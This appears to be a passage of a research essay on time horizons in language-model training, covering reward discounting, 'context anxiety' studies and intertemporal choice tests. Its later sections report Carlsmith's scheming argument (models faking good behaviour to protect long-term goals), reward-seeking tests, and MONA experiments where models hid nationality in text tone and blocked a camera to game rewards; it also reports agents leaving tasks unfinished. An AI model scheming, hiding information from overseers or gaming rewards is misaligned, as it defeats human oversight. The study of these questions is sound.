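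| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 | −14% |

Answers became shorter in all twelve comparisons, and accuracy fell noticeably in only one, by 1.2 points. The large gains on the AMC and AIME competitions are weaker evidence. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's five-point gain means it solved fewer than two more problems on average.

The way the researchers chose γ also favours this result, because they reported the setting with the shortest answers among those that matched undiscounted accuracy in training. The figures in the table come from separate evaluation runs, so this choice doesn't guarantee the accuracy. But the experiment shows only that some γ is harmless for these models, not that any γ close to 1 is. Shorter answers would also have given the discounted models fewer training tokens, so where this mattered the researchers evened out the number, for instance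 by giving those models more attempts.

In a further experiment with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lowering γ reliably shortened answers but could make them less accurate. Ayoub and colleagues also warn of a collapse in which the model learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. They prevented this by penalising the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

Most answers in these experiments were a few hundred tokens long. With γ = 0.9999, an answer of 300 tokens keeps 97% of its reward, but one of 100,000 tokens, which is plausible for a long programming task, keeps 0.005%. A γ close enough to 1 for the long task would hardly shorten the short answers. Developers who train one model on both kinds of task would probably need a different γ for each, much as DeepSeek uses several length penalties.

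For correct answers, discounting the reward is equivalent to a particular penalty per token. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how much text remains. They penalize each token by 1 − γ and discount later penalties, so the total penalty for an answer of L tokens is 1 − γ^L. Subtracting that from a reward of 1 leaves γ^L, the discounted reward.

Discounting and a per-token penalty differ when the answer is wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem if it thinks for 10,000 tokens and no chance otherwise. With γ = 0.9999, trying is worth 0.1 × 0.37, or about 0.04, so the model should try. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, trying loses 0.5 for an average gain of 0.1, so the model should give up at once. A per-token penalty therefore trains a model to abandon hard problems as well as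 to solve easy ones quickly, unless the developer applies it only to correct answers.

### The hazard of the model's own mistakes

A model can also lose the reward through its own errors. If each step of a plan has an independent chance h of ruining it, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − h)^n

This is the survival function from the first section, with a mistake in place of death. A plan of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time when h = 1% and 90% of the time when h = 0.1%. Yang and colleagues note that the chance of finding a correct solution during training falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, so a weak model rarely finds a long solution that it could learn from.

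Training therefore rewards an unreliable model for short plans even when the objective doesn't penalize token use. Suppose a plan of 10 steps earns 1 if it works and a plan of 100 steps earns 2. With h = 1%, the short plan earns an average of 0.90 and the long one 0.73. With h = 0.5%, they earn 0.95 and 1.21. The long plan becomes better once h falls below about 0.77%, with no change to the objective.

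Some of these mistakes are close to literal death. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents in training have deleted critical programs and even the whole filesystem of their simulated computer. DeepSeek counts the resulting crash as a failed run. The agent can avoid this hazard, so it isn't equivalent to a constant discount factor γ.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the model notices and repairs 90% of them, a 1% error rate per step becomes an effective hazard of 0.1%. Even if checking doubled the plan from 100 steps to 200, the chance of success would rise from 37% to 82%. This is why longer answers can be more accurate, as on MathArena Apex, even though they give the model more chances to make mistakes. The hazard favours plans with fewer steps where a mistake could be irreparable, which are not always the plans with the fewest tokens.

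In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that METR's measurements fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each model would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. With a constant hazard, the model should also succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as that horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

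Under a constant hazard, a model with a half-life of 30 minutes should succeed on 95% of tasks that take a person two minutes and 50% of those that take half an hour. But Fithian later found that difficulty hardly rises over that range. The two may conflict because a person's time is a poor measure of the number of risky steps, since a task may take longer only because there is more to read or type.

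Assuming a constant hazard still gives a rough estimate of how quickly this source of impatience is shrinking. The leading models' current time horizon is about a working week. If that means a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 40 hours, the hazard is about 1.7% per hour of human work, and the models should succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 13 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 35 minutes. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the hazard will fall to a tenth of its present level within a year.

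As a model becomes more reliable, the developer's token price, rather than the chance of error, comes to determine how long a plan is worth pursuing. Suppose a plan is worth at most 1, and each step takes 1,000 tokens at a price of 0.00001 each, or 0.01 in total. If the model has a 10% chance of ruining the plan at each step, the expected loss from errors is up to ten times the token cost. If that chance is 0.1%, the token cost is at least ten times the expected loss.

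### Does the learning algorithm discount too?

Some training code contains a second number that looks like a discount factor. In algorithms with a critic, which estimates future reward, the advantage of an action is how much better things went than the critic expected. Many implementations estimate it by adding up the later changes in the critic's predictions, with less weight on those further away. The weight shrinks by a factor of γ × λ per step. (This λ is a setting of the estimator and has nothing to do with the hazard rate.)

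With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a change in predicted reward 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006. If γ were 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away would be worth only 0.6% of its size, and a different policy would be best. Lowering λ does not change the reward's value and only limits how far back the algorithm passes information about it.

Suppose a model chooses an approach that raises its chance of success from 50% to 80%. If the critic's value estimate reflects this immediately, the choice gets its full credit of 0.3 whatever λ is. If the estimate rises only 100 tokens later, the choice still gets 0.3 with λ = 1, but with λ = 0.95 it gets 0.3 × 0.95^100, or about 0.002. A low λ combined with a poor critic can therefore make a model more short-sighted than its objective, because early choices get too little credit for the model to learn reliably which ones helped.

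GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic. It gives every token in an answer the same credit, so the first word of a long solution counts as much as the last. Zhang and colleagues trained a length predictor, which is a kind of critic, and found that λ = 1 worked best for training it.

Developers can also change how much each token contributes to learning without changing the reward. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) gives less weight to tokens that follow many uncertain choices, and one version does this only for answers that scored below average. On a 3-billion-parameter model, this version reached the same final accuracy as ordinary GRPO, 84.6%, and Chawla and colleagues report that rewards varied much less during training. The variance result is doubtful because they list exactly the same GRPO variance for this model as for one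 half its size, which suggests a copying error. This version reduces how much the model learns from the late tokens of a failed answer, but the reward for a correct answer still doesn't depend on the length of the text before it.

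## Do language models act as if their time were short?

Training with token limits or penalties gives a model an incentive to finish early. Some models stop well before they run out of tokens, but others miss real deadlines because they don't hurry enough. It takes some care to tell whether either behaviour reflects a short time horizon.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. During a long job, the window fills with instructions, files the model reads and its own earlier work. The researchers use the term "context anxiety" for when a model rushes, stops early or gives up because it wrongly estimates that its token budget is too small. The term describes behaviour and does not mean that the model feels anxious.

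### Stopping with room to spare

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that the model began summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it neared its token limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of tokens left. It consistently underestimated how many remained, though its estimates were very precise.

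Cognition stopped the model from taking shortcuts by turning on a mode with a context window of one million tokens but capping use at 200,000.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour when it used Sonnet 4.5 to build software over many hours. When an agent's context window fills up, the harness (the program that runs the model and manages its context) usually replaces the earlier history with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Sonnet 4.5 still tended to wrap up early with this method, called compaction, so Anthropic used resets instead. A reset clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads notes left by the previous one. This worked, but it took more time and tokens, and the new agent depended on the quality of the notes.

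Anthropic found that the behaviour had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5 and stopped using the resets. Its later *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as "gone". Both accounts come from engineering work rather than controlled comparisons, and neither explains what caused the change. Cognition's view of newer models has also improved. *Working at the frontier*, a promotional Anthropic article from July 2026, describes Cognition as trusting Claude Fable 5 to work through the night.

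### Giving up on a long answer

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic study of context anxiety. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so the experimenters knew how long each answer had to be. They gave six models 270 problems with 2 to 12 disks.

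A judge model then read the reasoning that each model wrote before its answer and looked for remarks that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues attributed a failure to context anxiety if the model gave up with such a remark, and to lack of ability if it tried and got the answer wrong. The last two columns of the table give the number of moves multiplied by the researchers' estimate of the tokens per move, 25 for Claude models and 13 for the others.

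| Model | Failures due to context anxiety | Output limit in tokens | Tokens to write out 10 disks | Tokens to write out 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 25,600 | 102,400 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 13,300 | 53,200 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 13,300 | 53,200 |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 13,300 | 53,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 25,600 | 102,400 |
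| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 13,300 | 53,200 |

Igbinedion and colleagues say that every problem fitted within the models' limits, but by their own estimates the 12-disk problem exceeded the Claude models' limits. A Claude model that said it could not write out that answer was therefore right. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had fewer than 7,000 tokens to spare at 12 disks, and if the limit covered reasoning, their reasoning had to fit in that space too. Some of the failures in the table are therefore not context anxiety in the proper sense.

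The judging was also unreliable. Three people who labelled 50 samples of reasoning often disagreed. Measured against their consensus, a panel of judge models wrongly flagged 21% of the samples without context anxiety and missed 20% of those with it. The large gap between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably real, but the smaller differences may not be.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition complained about, rarely failed this way on the puzzle. But Cognition's agent hurried as it used up its context window, whereas a model facing the puzzle decides near the start whether to write out a long list. A model could easily have one problem without the other.

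When the same model answered problems with the same number of disks, its answers were 15 percentage points less accurate if they showed signs of context anxiety. Correct answers with these signs were 54% longer than those without. This does not prove that context anxiety lowered accuracy, because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may write more and then remark on the length. Longer reasoning also has more places for such a remark. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, answers with signs of context anxiety were again less accurate, but the correct ones were shorter than those without.

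Igbinedion and colleagues attribute context anxiety to poor estimates of length. After each answer, they showed the model its solution and asked how many tokens it contained. The models overestimated by 24% on average when they had shown context anxiety and underestimated by 19% when they had not. But the models made these estimates after answering, so the estimates do not show what a model expected when it gave up.

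An error of 24% is also too small to explain most of the behaviour. A ten-disk solution takes DeepSeek R1 about 13,300 tokens. Overestimating that by 24% gives about 16,500, far below its limit of 60,000. A 24% overestimate would make an answer seem too long only if the answer filled more than 80% of the limit.

The clearest example is GPT-OSS-20B, which Igbinedion and colleagues used for a training experiment. It showed context anxiety on 63% of seven-disk problems, for which the full answer has 127 moves and takes about 1,650 tokens. After training, the same model sometimes wrote 38,000 tokens on a problem. It seems to have avoided writing out long lists, whether or not they would fit in its context window.

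Training reduced this behaviour fairly easily. Igbinedion and colleagues trained the model to imitate the reasoning in correct solutions that showed no signs of context anxiety. They trained it only on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers. Context anxiety fell from 5% to 2% of answers with three disks, from 28% to 12% with five, and from 63% to 34% with seven.

Accuracy improved much less. With five disks, the model solved 25 of 30 problems, up from 23, and with seven disks it solved two, up from one. Most of its failures with seven disks therefore had another cause, even when it had also remarked on the length. After training on all correct solutions, including those with signs of context anxiety, the model solved only 14 of the 30 five-disk problems.

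The trained model also improved on a task it had not practised, finding the shortest path on five-by-five grids in 9 of 30 problems, up from 1. But the version trained on all correct solutions found it in 7, so most of this gain came from practice in reasoning and not from removing context anxiety.

### Making room before it is needed

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) studied newer models. They let each model decide when to summarise part of its history and which part, rather than leaving compaction to the harness. They set context limits ranging from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and showed the model how much of its context was in use. The models answered 90 questions about US government finances by searching a large set of documents, and entered 22 machine-learning competitions.

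One version of the instructions had the model consider compaction only when it had used 85% of its budget, and another left out this threshold. The table shows when models first compacted their history under each version, and what they did when warned that a 64,000-token budget was nearly full.

| Model | First compaction with and without the 85% instruction | Response to a warning |
|---|---|---|
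| GPT-6.1 Sol | Changed less than in the other models | Usually compacted, after reading the documentation in 69% of cases |
| Kimi K3 | 84% and 29% of a 128,000-token budget | Usually compacted, and did so at once in 49% of cases |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83% and 40% of a 256,000-token budget | Usually compacted, after inspecting its history in 46% of cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Almost never, and 16% of a 128,000-token budget | Usually gave a final answer |

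Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 first compacted its history after only about 20,000 tokens, and Kimi K3 after about 37,000. Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too. But unlike stopping early, compacting early makes room for more work. An agent that expected a very long job might sensibly save space from the start, so this behaviour alone does not show a short horizon.

Early compaction can also do harm, because a summary may leave out something the agent needs later. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 percentage points lower without the timing instruction than when the harness managed their context. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss. But with a budget of only 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 read 41% fewer tokens in total than under the harness and scored slightly higher, at 43% instead of 41%.

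Claude Opus 5.5's response to warnings is closer to what Cognition saw. It usually finished instead of using its tool for making more room, which it used in only 4% of tasks overall. At small budgets, it also scored lower than when the harness compacted its history automatically. This qualifies Anthropic's report that the behaviour had disappeared, although that report concerned an earlier model and the warnings here were accurate. A model that does not use compaction well may do better to give its best answer before it runs out of room.

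Devoto and colleagues conjecture that Kimi K3 learned to use tokens sparingly, even when it had plenty left, because its developers penalised overly long runs during reinforcement learning. They did not test this by training the same model with and without the penalty.

### Missing a real deadline

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, found that language models often do not hurry when time is short. We would expect them to if training had made them hurry in general. Two copies of a model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job offer, including the salary, signing bonus, holidays and start date. Each message used up time as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute.

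When the experimenters stated the time limit only at the start, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When each message also included the number of seconds left, they reached a deal in 97 (32%). The offers were almost equally good, but the models were much more likely to accept them when they could see the countdown.

The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a set time, so it was able to negotiate and finish within a limit. An average message had about 93 words and took 37 seconds, so five messages would take about three minutes. If messages were about as long under both kinds of limit, even the shortest time limit left enough time for a deal.

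These models made the opposite mistake to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept bargaining as if they had more time than they did. Pardo and colleagues' simulated agents had a similar problem when they could not observe how many steps remained. Language models can count messages in the conversation, but the text doesn't show how many seconds have passed unless someone adds that information. The training described in the last section also counts tokens, not seconds, so it gives a model little practice at tracking elapsed time.

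In another version, each message reminded the model to act with urgency because the deadline was approaching, but didn't say how much time was left. This produced more deals than the countdown. The model may have found it easier to respond to the word "urgency" than to work out what 137 remaining seconds meant for its next offer.

Other forms of help had mixed effects. Repeating the original time limit with every message raised GPT-4.1's rate from 40% to 47%, while a countdown raised it to 68%. Telling the models to estimate the elapsed time raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's rate from 2% to 36%, more than the countdown did, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of ten model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal with or without a countdown, so its results are weak evidence about its sense of time.

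### Why would a model hurry?

Penalising a model for the tokens it uses during training could make it use fewer in all its later work. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show that models can learn to use less computation. They trained a small model to search for information and edit its own context, with a bonus for successful runs that used less computation than other successful runs. Its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 42.5%, and its use of computation fell by 12%. Much of the gain in accuracy probably came from the ordinary reward for correct answers, which the model also received. Failed runs earned no bonus for using less computation, so unlike a token penalty on wrong answers, this training gave the model no reason to give up.

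A charge for tokens does not explain Cognition's result. The charge per token is the same whether the window holds 200,000 tokens or a million, so raising the stated limit should have made no difference. The model may instead have learned to finish before its tokens run out. If running out in training means no reward, a model that can tell how many tokens remain does better by finishing in time, but it will finish too early if it underestimates how many remain. Of the available explanations, this one fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 best, although Anthropic has not said whether it trained the model this way.

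The models in the NVIDIA study could see how much of the budget they had used, so miscounting can't explain why they compacted early. A trained habit of economy is a more plausible explanation. Any such habit is weak, since one sentence in the instructions delayed Kimi K3's first compaction from 29% of the budget to 84%.

Models may also imitate human writing. People rarely write out hundreds of moves in a puzzle, and often say a full list would be too long. A model trained on their text may say the same, even if it could produce the list in seconds. This would explain why GPT-OSS-20B objected to an answer of 1,650 tokens, and why a phrase about urgency affected negotiations more than a countdown did. But a length penalty could also have trained GPT-OSS-20B to avoid long lists, and the puzzle experiment cannot distinguish this from imitation.

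Finally, models may do worse as the context window fills, which would make it sensible to stop or summarise. Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence in this way on long tasks, but treats this as separate from context anxiety. Loss of coherence is unlikely to be the main reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried. The model still hurried after compaction had shortened the text, and it stopped hurrying when the stated limit was raised, even though the text was no shorter. Loss of coherence also does not justify the early compaction by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because compacting early lowered their scores when they had large budgets.

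Each explanation predicts that a different change would stop the hurry:

| Explanation | What should stop the hurry | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training charged for tokens | Training without the charge | Raising the stated limit |
| The model miscounts its tokens | An accurate count of the tokens left | Training without a token charge |
| The model imitates human writing | Training on examples that finish long answers | An accurate count of the tokens left |
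| Performance declines in long contexts | Shortening the text in the window | Raising the stated limit |

The most informative experiment would train two copies of one model, with the only difference being that one is penalised for long runs. Both would then do the same task with little text in the window, an accurate count of tokens and far more room than they need, so that neither miscounting nor a crowded window could cause hurry. If only the penalised copy finished early, the penalty would be the cause. If both did, the experimenters could test the model as it was before any reinforcement learning, and hurry at that stage would point to imitation.

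Experimenters could also vary how much the extra work improves the result. A model that has learned to weigh extra tokens against the improvement they bring should work longer when that improvement is large, as in the earlier calculations of when to stop thinking. If the model is copying a human remark about length, there is no reason to expect this adjustment.

### Money now or money later?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard psychological questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and a larger sum later. The questionnaire measures k, the discount rate in the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in days.

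They also tried a second method with two small Qwen3 models. For each question, they raised or lowered the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's answer changed. The next table converts each k from both methods into the sum that someone with that k would want in 30 days instead of $100 now.

| Group and method | k per day | Sum wanted in 30 days for $100 now |
|---|---|---|
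| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | $139 |
| People in treatment for heroin use, questionnaire | 0.025 | $175 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $108 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $105 |
| Qwen3-4B, median from changing the later sum | 0.018 | $154 |
| Qwen3-8B, median from changing the later sum | 0.057 | $271 |

On the questionnaire, the models discounted five to eight times less than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a range of three to eight times, but the lower end appears to come from telling Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin patient. With the second method, the same two Qwen models were less patient than people, though Qwen3-8B had a measurable switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions. Whether these models look patient or impatient therefore depends on the method.

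Some individual answers make no sense at any discount rate in the table. Qwen3-4B preferred $31 today to $620 in a week when it had to explain its reasoning before answering. By the formula from the first section, only a 95% risk of never receiving the money would justify that choice. When playing a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. It gave almost identical reasons both times, and they supported taking the money today.

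In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer delays, the opposite of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, as people do, but hardly discounted over short ones. A single value of k can't describe choices like Qwen3-4B's, even if the model's questionnaire answers look consistent.

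Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take deadlines into account. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some questions added a date by which the money had to be useful. If that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the sum that would arrive too late. It nearly always chose whichever option came first, so its answer changed when the experimenters swapped the order. Qwen3-4B chose the late sum 82% of the time when the deadline was two years away. Most of the small open models were right less than half the time, while the large commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were right 95% to 100% of the time.

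Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a simple rule of choosing the earlier sum for any deadline under ten years. But the larger sum arrived after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would make the same choices. If the larger sum arrived after seven years instead, a model that reasons should switch at seven years, while a model with a fixed rule should still switch at ten. The smaller Claude models show some evidence of a fixed rule, since they began to choose according to the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

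Even without a deadline, some models had no stable preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later money when that option came second, but only 23% of the time when it came first. GPT-5.4 behaved more sensibly, choosing $100,000 in ten years 62.5% of the time and always waiting for $300,000 or more. Waiting for the $100,000 returns about 18% a year, so a model that is nearly undecided about waiting discounts at about that rate.

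Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found a pattern of activity in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that differed between short-term and long-term choices, and added it to the network as the model ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. The model's open-ended answers also shifted from immediate problems towards longer-term strategy. Stronger settings made its writing worse.

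### Would patience with money mean patience at work?

A model can choose the larger, later payment in every question about money and still hurry through its work. It never receives the money and has nothing to spend it on, so its answers may reflect what people write about saving, or what a helpful assistant would recommend, rather than its own patience.

Training also does not link the discount on a model's rewards to the delays the model writes about. Suppose a developer discounts reward by 0.9999 per token. Writing "$100 today" takes about as many tokens as writing "$110 in a year", and a grader would score either answer immediately. The discount therefore favours only answers that take fewer tokens to reach, whatever delay they describe. A model trained this way could keep its reasoning as short as possible and still advise everyone to save for retirement.

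Conversely, a model might prefer money today because of remarks about inflation in its training text, yet still spend 100,000 tokens on a difficult proof. To find out how closely the two kinds of patience are related, researchers would have to measure both in the same models. They could also take the long-term pattern that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found and add it while a model does a long task. If the model then stopped taking shortcuts, the two kinds of patience would have something in common inside the network.

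A more direct test would let an agent use tokens now to save tokens later in the same task. Suppose a coding agent has to correct many files. It can correct each one by hand, or first use 2,000 tokens to write a tool that saves 500 tokens per file. The tool breaks even after four files, so an agent with ten files left should write the tool if it doesn't discount later savings.

The experimenter could then delay the savings by putting other work between writing the tool and correcting the files. An agent that writes the tool when the files come next, but not when they come 50,000 tokens later, gives less weight to distant savings. To rule out miscounting and forgetting, the experimenter would have to show the agent an accurate token count and remind it of the files still to come. The longest delay at which it still wrote the tool would measure its effective planning horizon in tokens.

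## Does a horizon learned in training carry over to longer or unending tasks?

Suppose a developer trains a model in episodes of at most 100,000 tokens, and a company then gives it a project that runs for a year. Anyone who expects the model to neglect the later months of the project is relying on three claims:

- Training rewards only results that arrive within an episode.
- The model comes to weigh time in the same way.
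- It goes on weighing time that way when nothing is about to cut it off.

There is good evidence that most training rewards only results within an episode, but very little on whether a horizon learned there lasts.

### Does training reward only what happens within an episode?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether training could produce models that behave well in order to gain power later. Such models would need goals that reach beyond the episode, and Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit a developer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but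 not longer, because no update can depend on events after training ends.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a small task to find out when the two kinds of episode differ. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point now but subtracts one point on the next step, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5. They set the discount factor γ to 0, so only the current step counted and defecting was the best choice.

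Ordinary learning algorithms almost always learned to defect. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, large populations of learners often ended up cooperating, even though each learner's own objective still ignored the future. This method trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to have higher rewards when the method compared them, so it copied them.

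Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings, sometimes cooperated even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It mostly repeated its previous action, so its estimates came mainly from cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0 points, and defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5. Cooperating could therefore look as good as defecting, even though defecting always earned more on the current step.

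Krueger and colleagues largely prevented cooperation by moving learners between copies of the task, so that each learner's cooperation benefited a different learner. This method did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation.

A discount factor in the code therefore does not determine which consequences training rewards. Something similar could happen if a company trained several versions of a model on one-hour tasks and kept the version whose projects went best over a month. Carlsmith expects this kind of outer selection to be much weaker than the training updates. That seems right, because choosing one of ten versions provides much less information than thousands of updates.

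Training on short episodes can also reward a policy that plans far ahead, because a supervisor can reward actions now that seem likely to pay off later. In Carlsmith's example, a developer rewards a model for actions that look good for a company's long-term profit. Nothing that happens after the episode affects the reward, but the model may still earn the most reward by actually pursuing long-term profit.

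### Why training is silent about later consequences

Suppose a developer rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. ("Wanting" here means only that treating the model as if it had this goal predicts its behaviour well.) If nothing it does in the ten minutes affects how many coins it can get later, both goals lead to the same actions and the same reward. The training updates depend only on those actions and rewards, so they don't directly push the model towards one goal rather than the other.

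Suppose the model can either collect 10 coins, or collect 8 and build a machine that makes 100 more the next day. A model that wants coins over all time builds the machine and gets the lower reward, so training pushes it away from that choice. Training penalises a model for caring about later consequences only when it gives up reward within the episode to act on them.

Such a concern could spread even if training never rewarded it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait, and applies it to reinforcement learning. In a toy example, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait was correlated with quality. Training made this trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not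 change.

For example, suppose 20% of a model's coding attempts include notes for whoever maintains the program next year. Writing the notes also exposes mistakes, so 60% of these attempts pass the tests, compared with 50% of the others. If training weighted attempts in proportion to their success, the share with notes would rise from 20% to 23% (0.12/0.52) after one round, even though nobody checked whether the notes helped anyone later. It is unknown whether real models acquire longer horizons this way.

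### Would a model's goals reach past the episode?

Carlsmith's main argument for expecting such goals is that goals do not normally have time limits. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, regardless of when. Making it indifferent to what happens after five minutes would take extra work.

Models may also measure time in tokens, clicks or simulated steps. A budget of 100 clicks might last a minute, or a week if a user replies slowly, so a goal limited in clicks may still extend past the episode in calendar time. Carlsmith adds that a model might start with disordered habits and later settle on a long-term goal by reflecting on them, as some people do after studying moral philosophy. Some people care about the next trillion years, although evolution has been running for only a few billion and cannot have selected for that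 concern.

But a goal that extends beyond the episode lowers the model's reward whenever it competes with the task. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing an appeal to the world to solve the problem within the next century, which training would penalise. Developers can also look for long-term goals by offering the model trades like the coin machine, and train it to refuse them. Carlsmith gives little weight to the comparison with human reflection, because many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

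Offering trades works less well once a model understands that it is in training. A model that wants coins over all time might take the 10 coins instead of the machine, to stop the developer from changing its goal. It would then behave the same as a model that cares only about the ten minutes.

Training might also lengthen the time horizon of a model's goals, because a model that wants to protect a distant goal has a motive to score well. Carlsmith doubts that this is easy, because gradient descent changes a model in tiny steps, guided by whether each step raises the reward, and a slightly longer horizon may bring no benefit if the model still cannot outlast its training. He compares this to trying to make someone who mainly wants to spend time with their family devote themselves to the far future by slightly adjusting their synapses. But he does not rule it out, because people are bad at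 guessing what many small steps can achieve.

The arguments in favour apply best to goals that don't reduce reward during training, and those against apply to goals that compete with it, so they conflict less than they seem to. Which arguments matter more depends largely on how often training tasks involve a real trade-off between results during the episode and results after it. Such trade-offs are probably rare where the environment resets after every episode.

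### What has later research found?

A model might also learn to pursue reward itself, in which case the end of the episode could matter a lot to it. In 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by teaching versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

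*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

If that is right, diverse training could tie a model's horizon more closely to its episodes, because a model that pursues only reward in the current episode gains nothing from what happens after it ends. But a reward-seeking model might also pursue reward in later episodes, and none of these experiments measured how models weigh delay. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends whose effects on behaviour Apollo Research wants to understand.

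### Does a model learn to weigh time as its training does?

The clearest evidence comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which deliberately shortened the horizon to stop models from learning multi-step schemes that a supervisor might not notice. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each step only with its own reward, as if γ were 0. To keep the model useful, an overseer adds to that reward an estimate of how much the step will help later.

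In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the right decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the reward for the decision also reinforced the rewriting. The model learned to encode nationality in its tone, such as by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than it could have without this information. With MONA, the model received the same rewards but did not learn to do this, because the reward for the later decision did not reinforce the rewriting.

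A simpler experiment varied the horizon step by step. An agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected this. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Agents trained with a short horizon did the task as intended, while those trained with a longer horizon learned to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

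Discounting has a similar effect on language-model agents that work over many turns. *ProCredit* (2026) calls it a "length tax" on every extra turn. In the paper's experiments, discounting shortened runs on tasks at all three difficulty levels.

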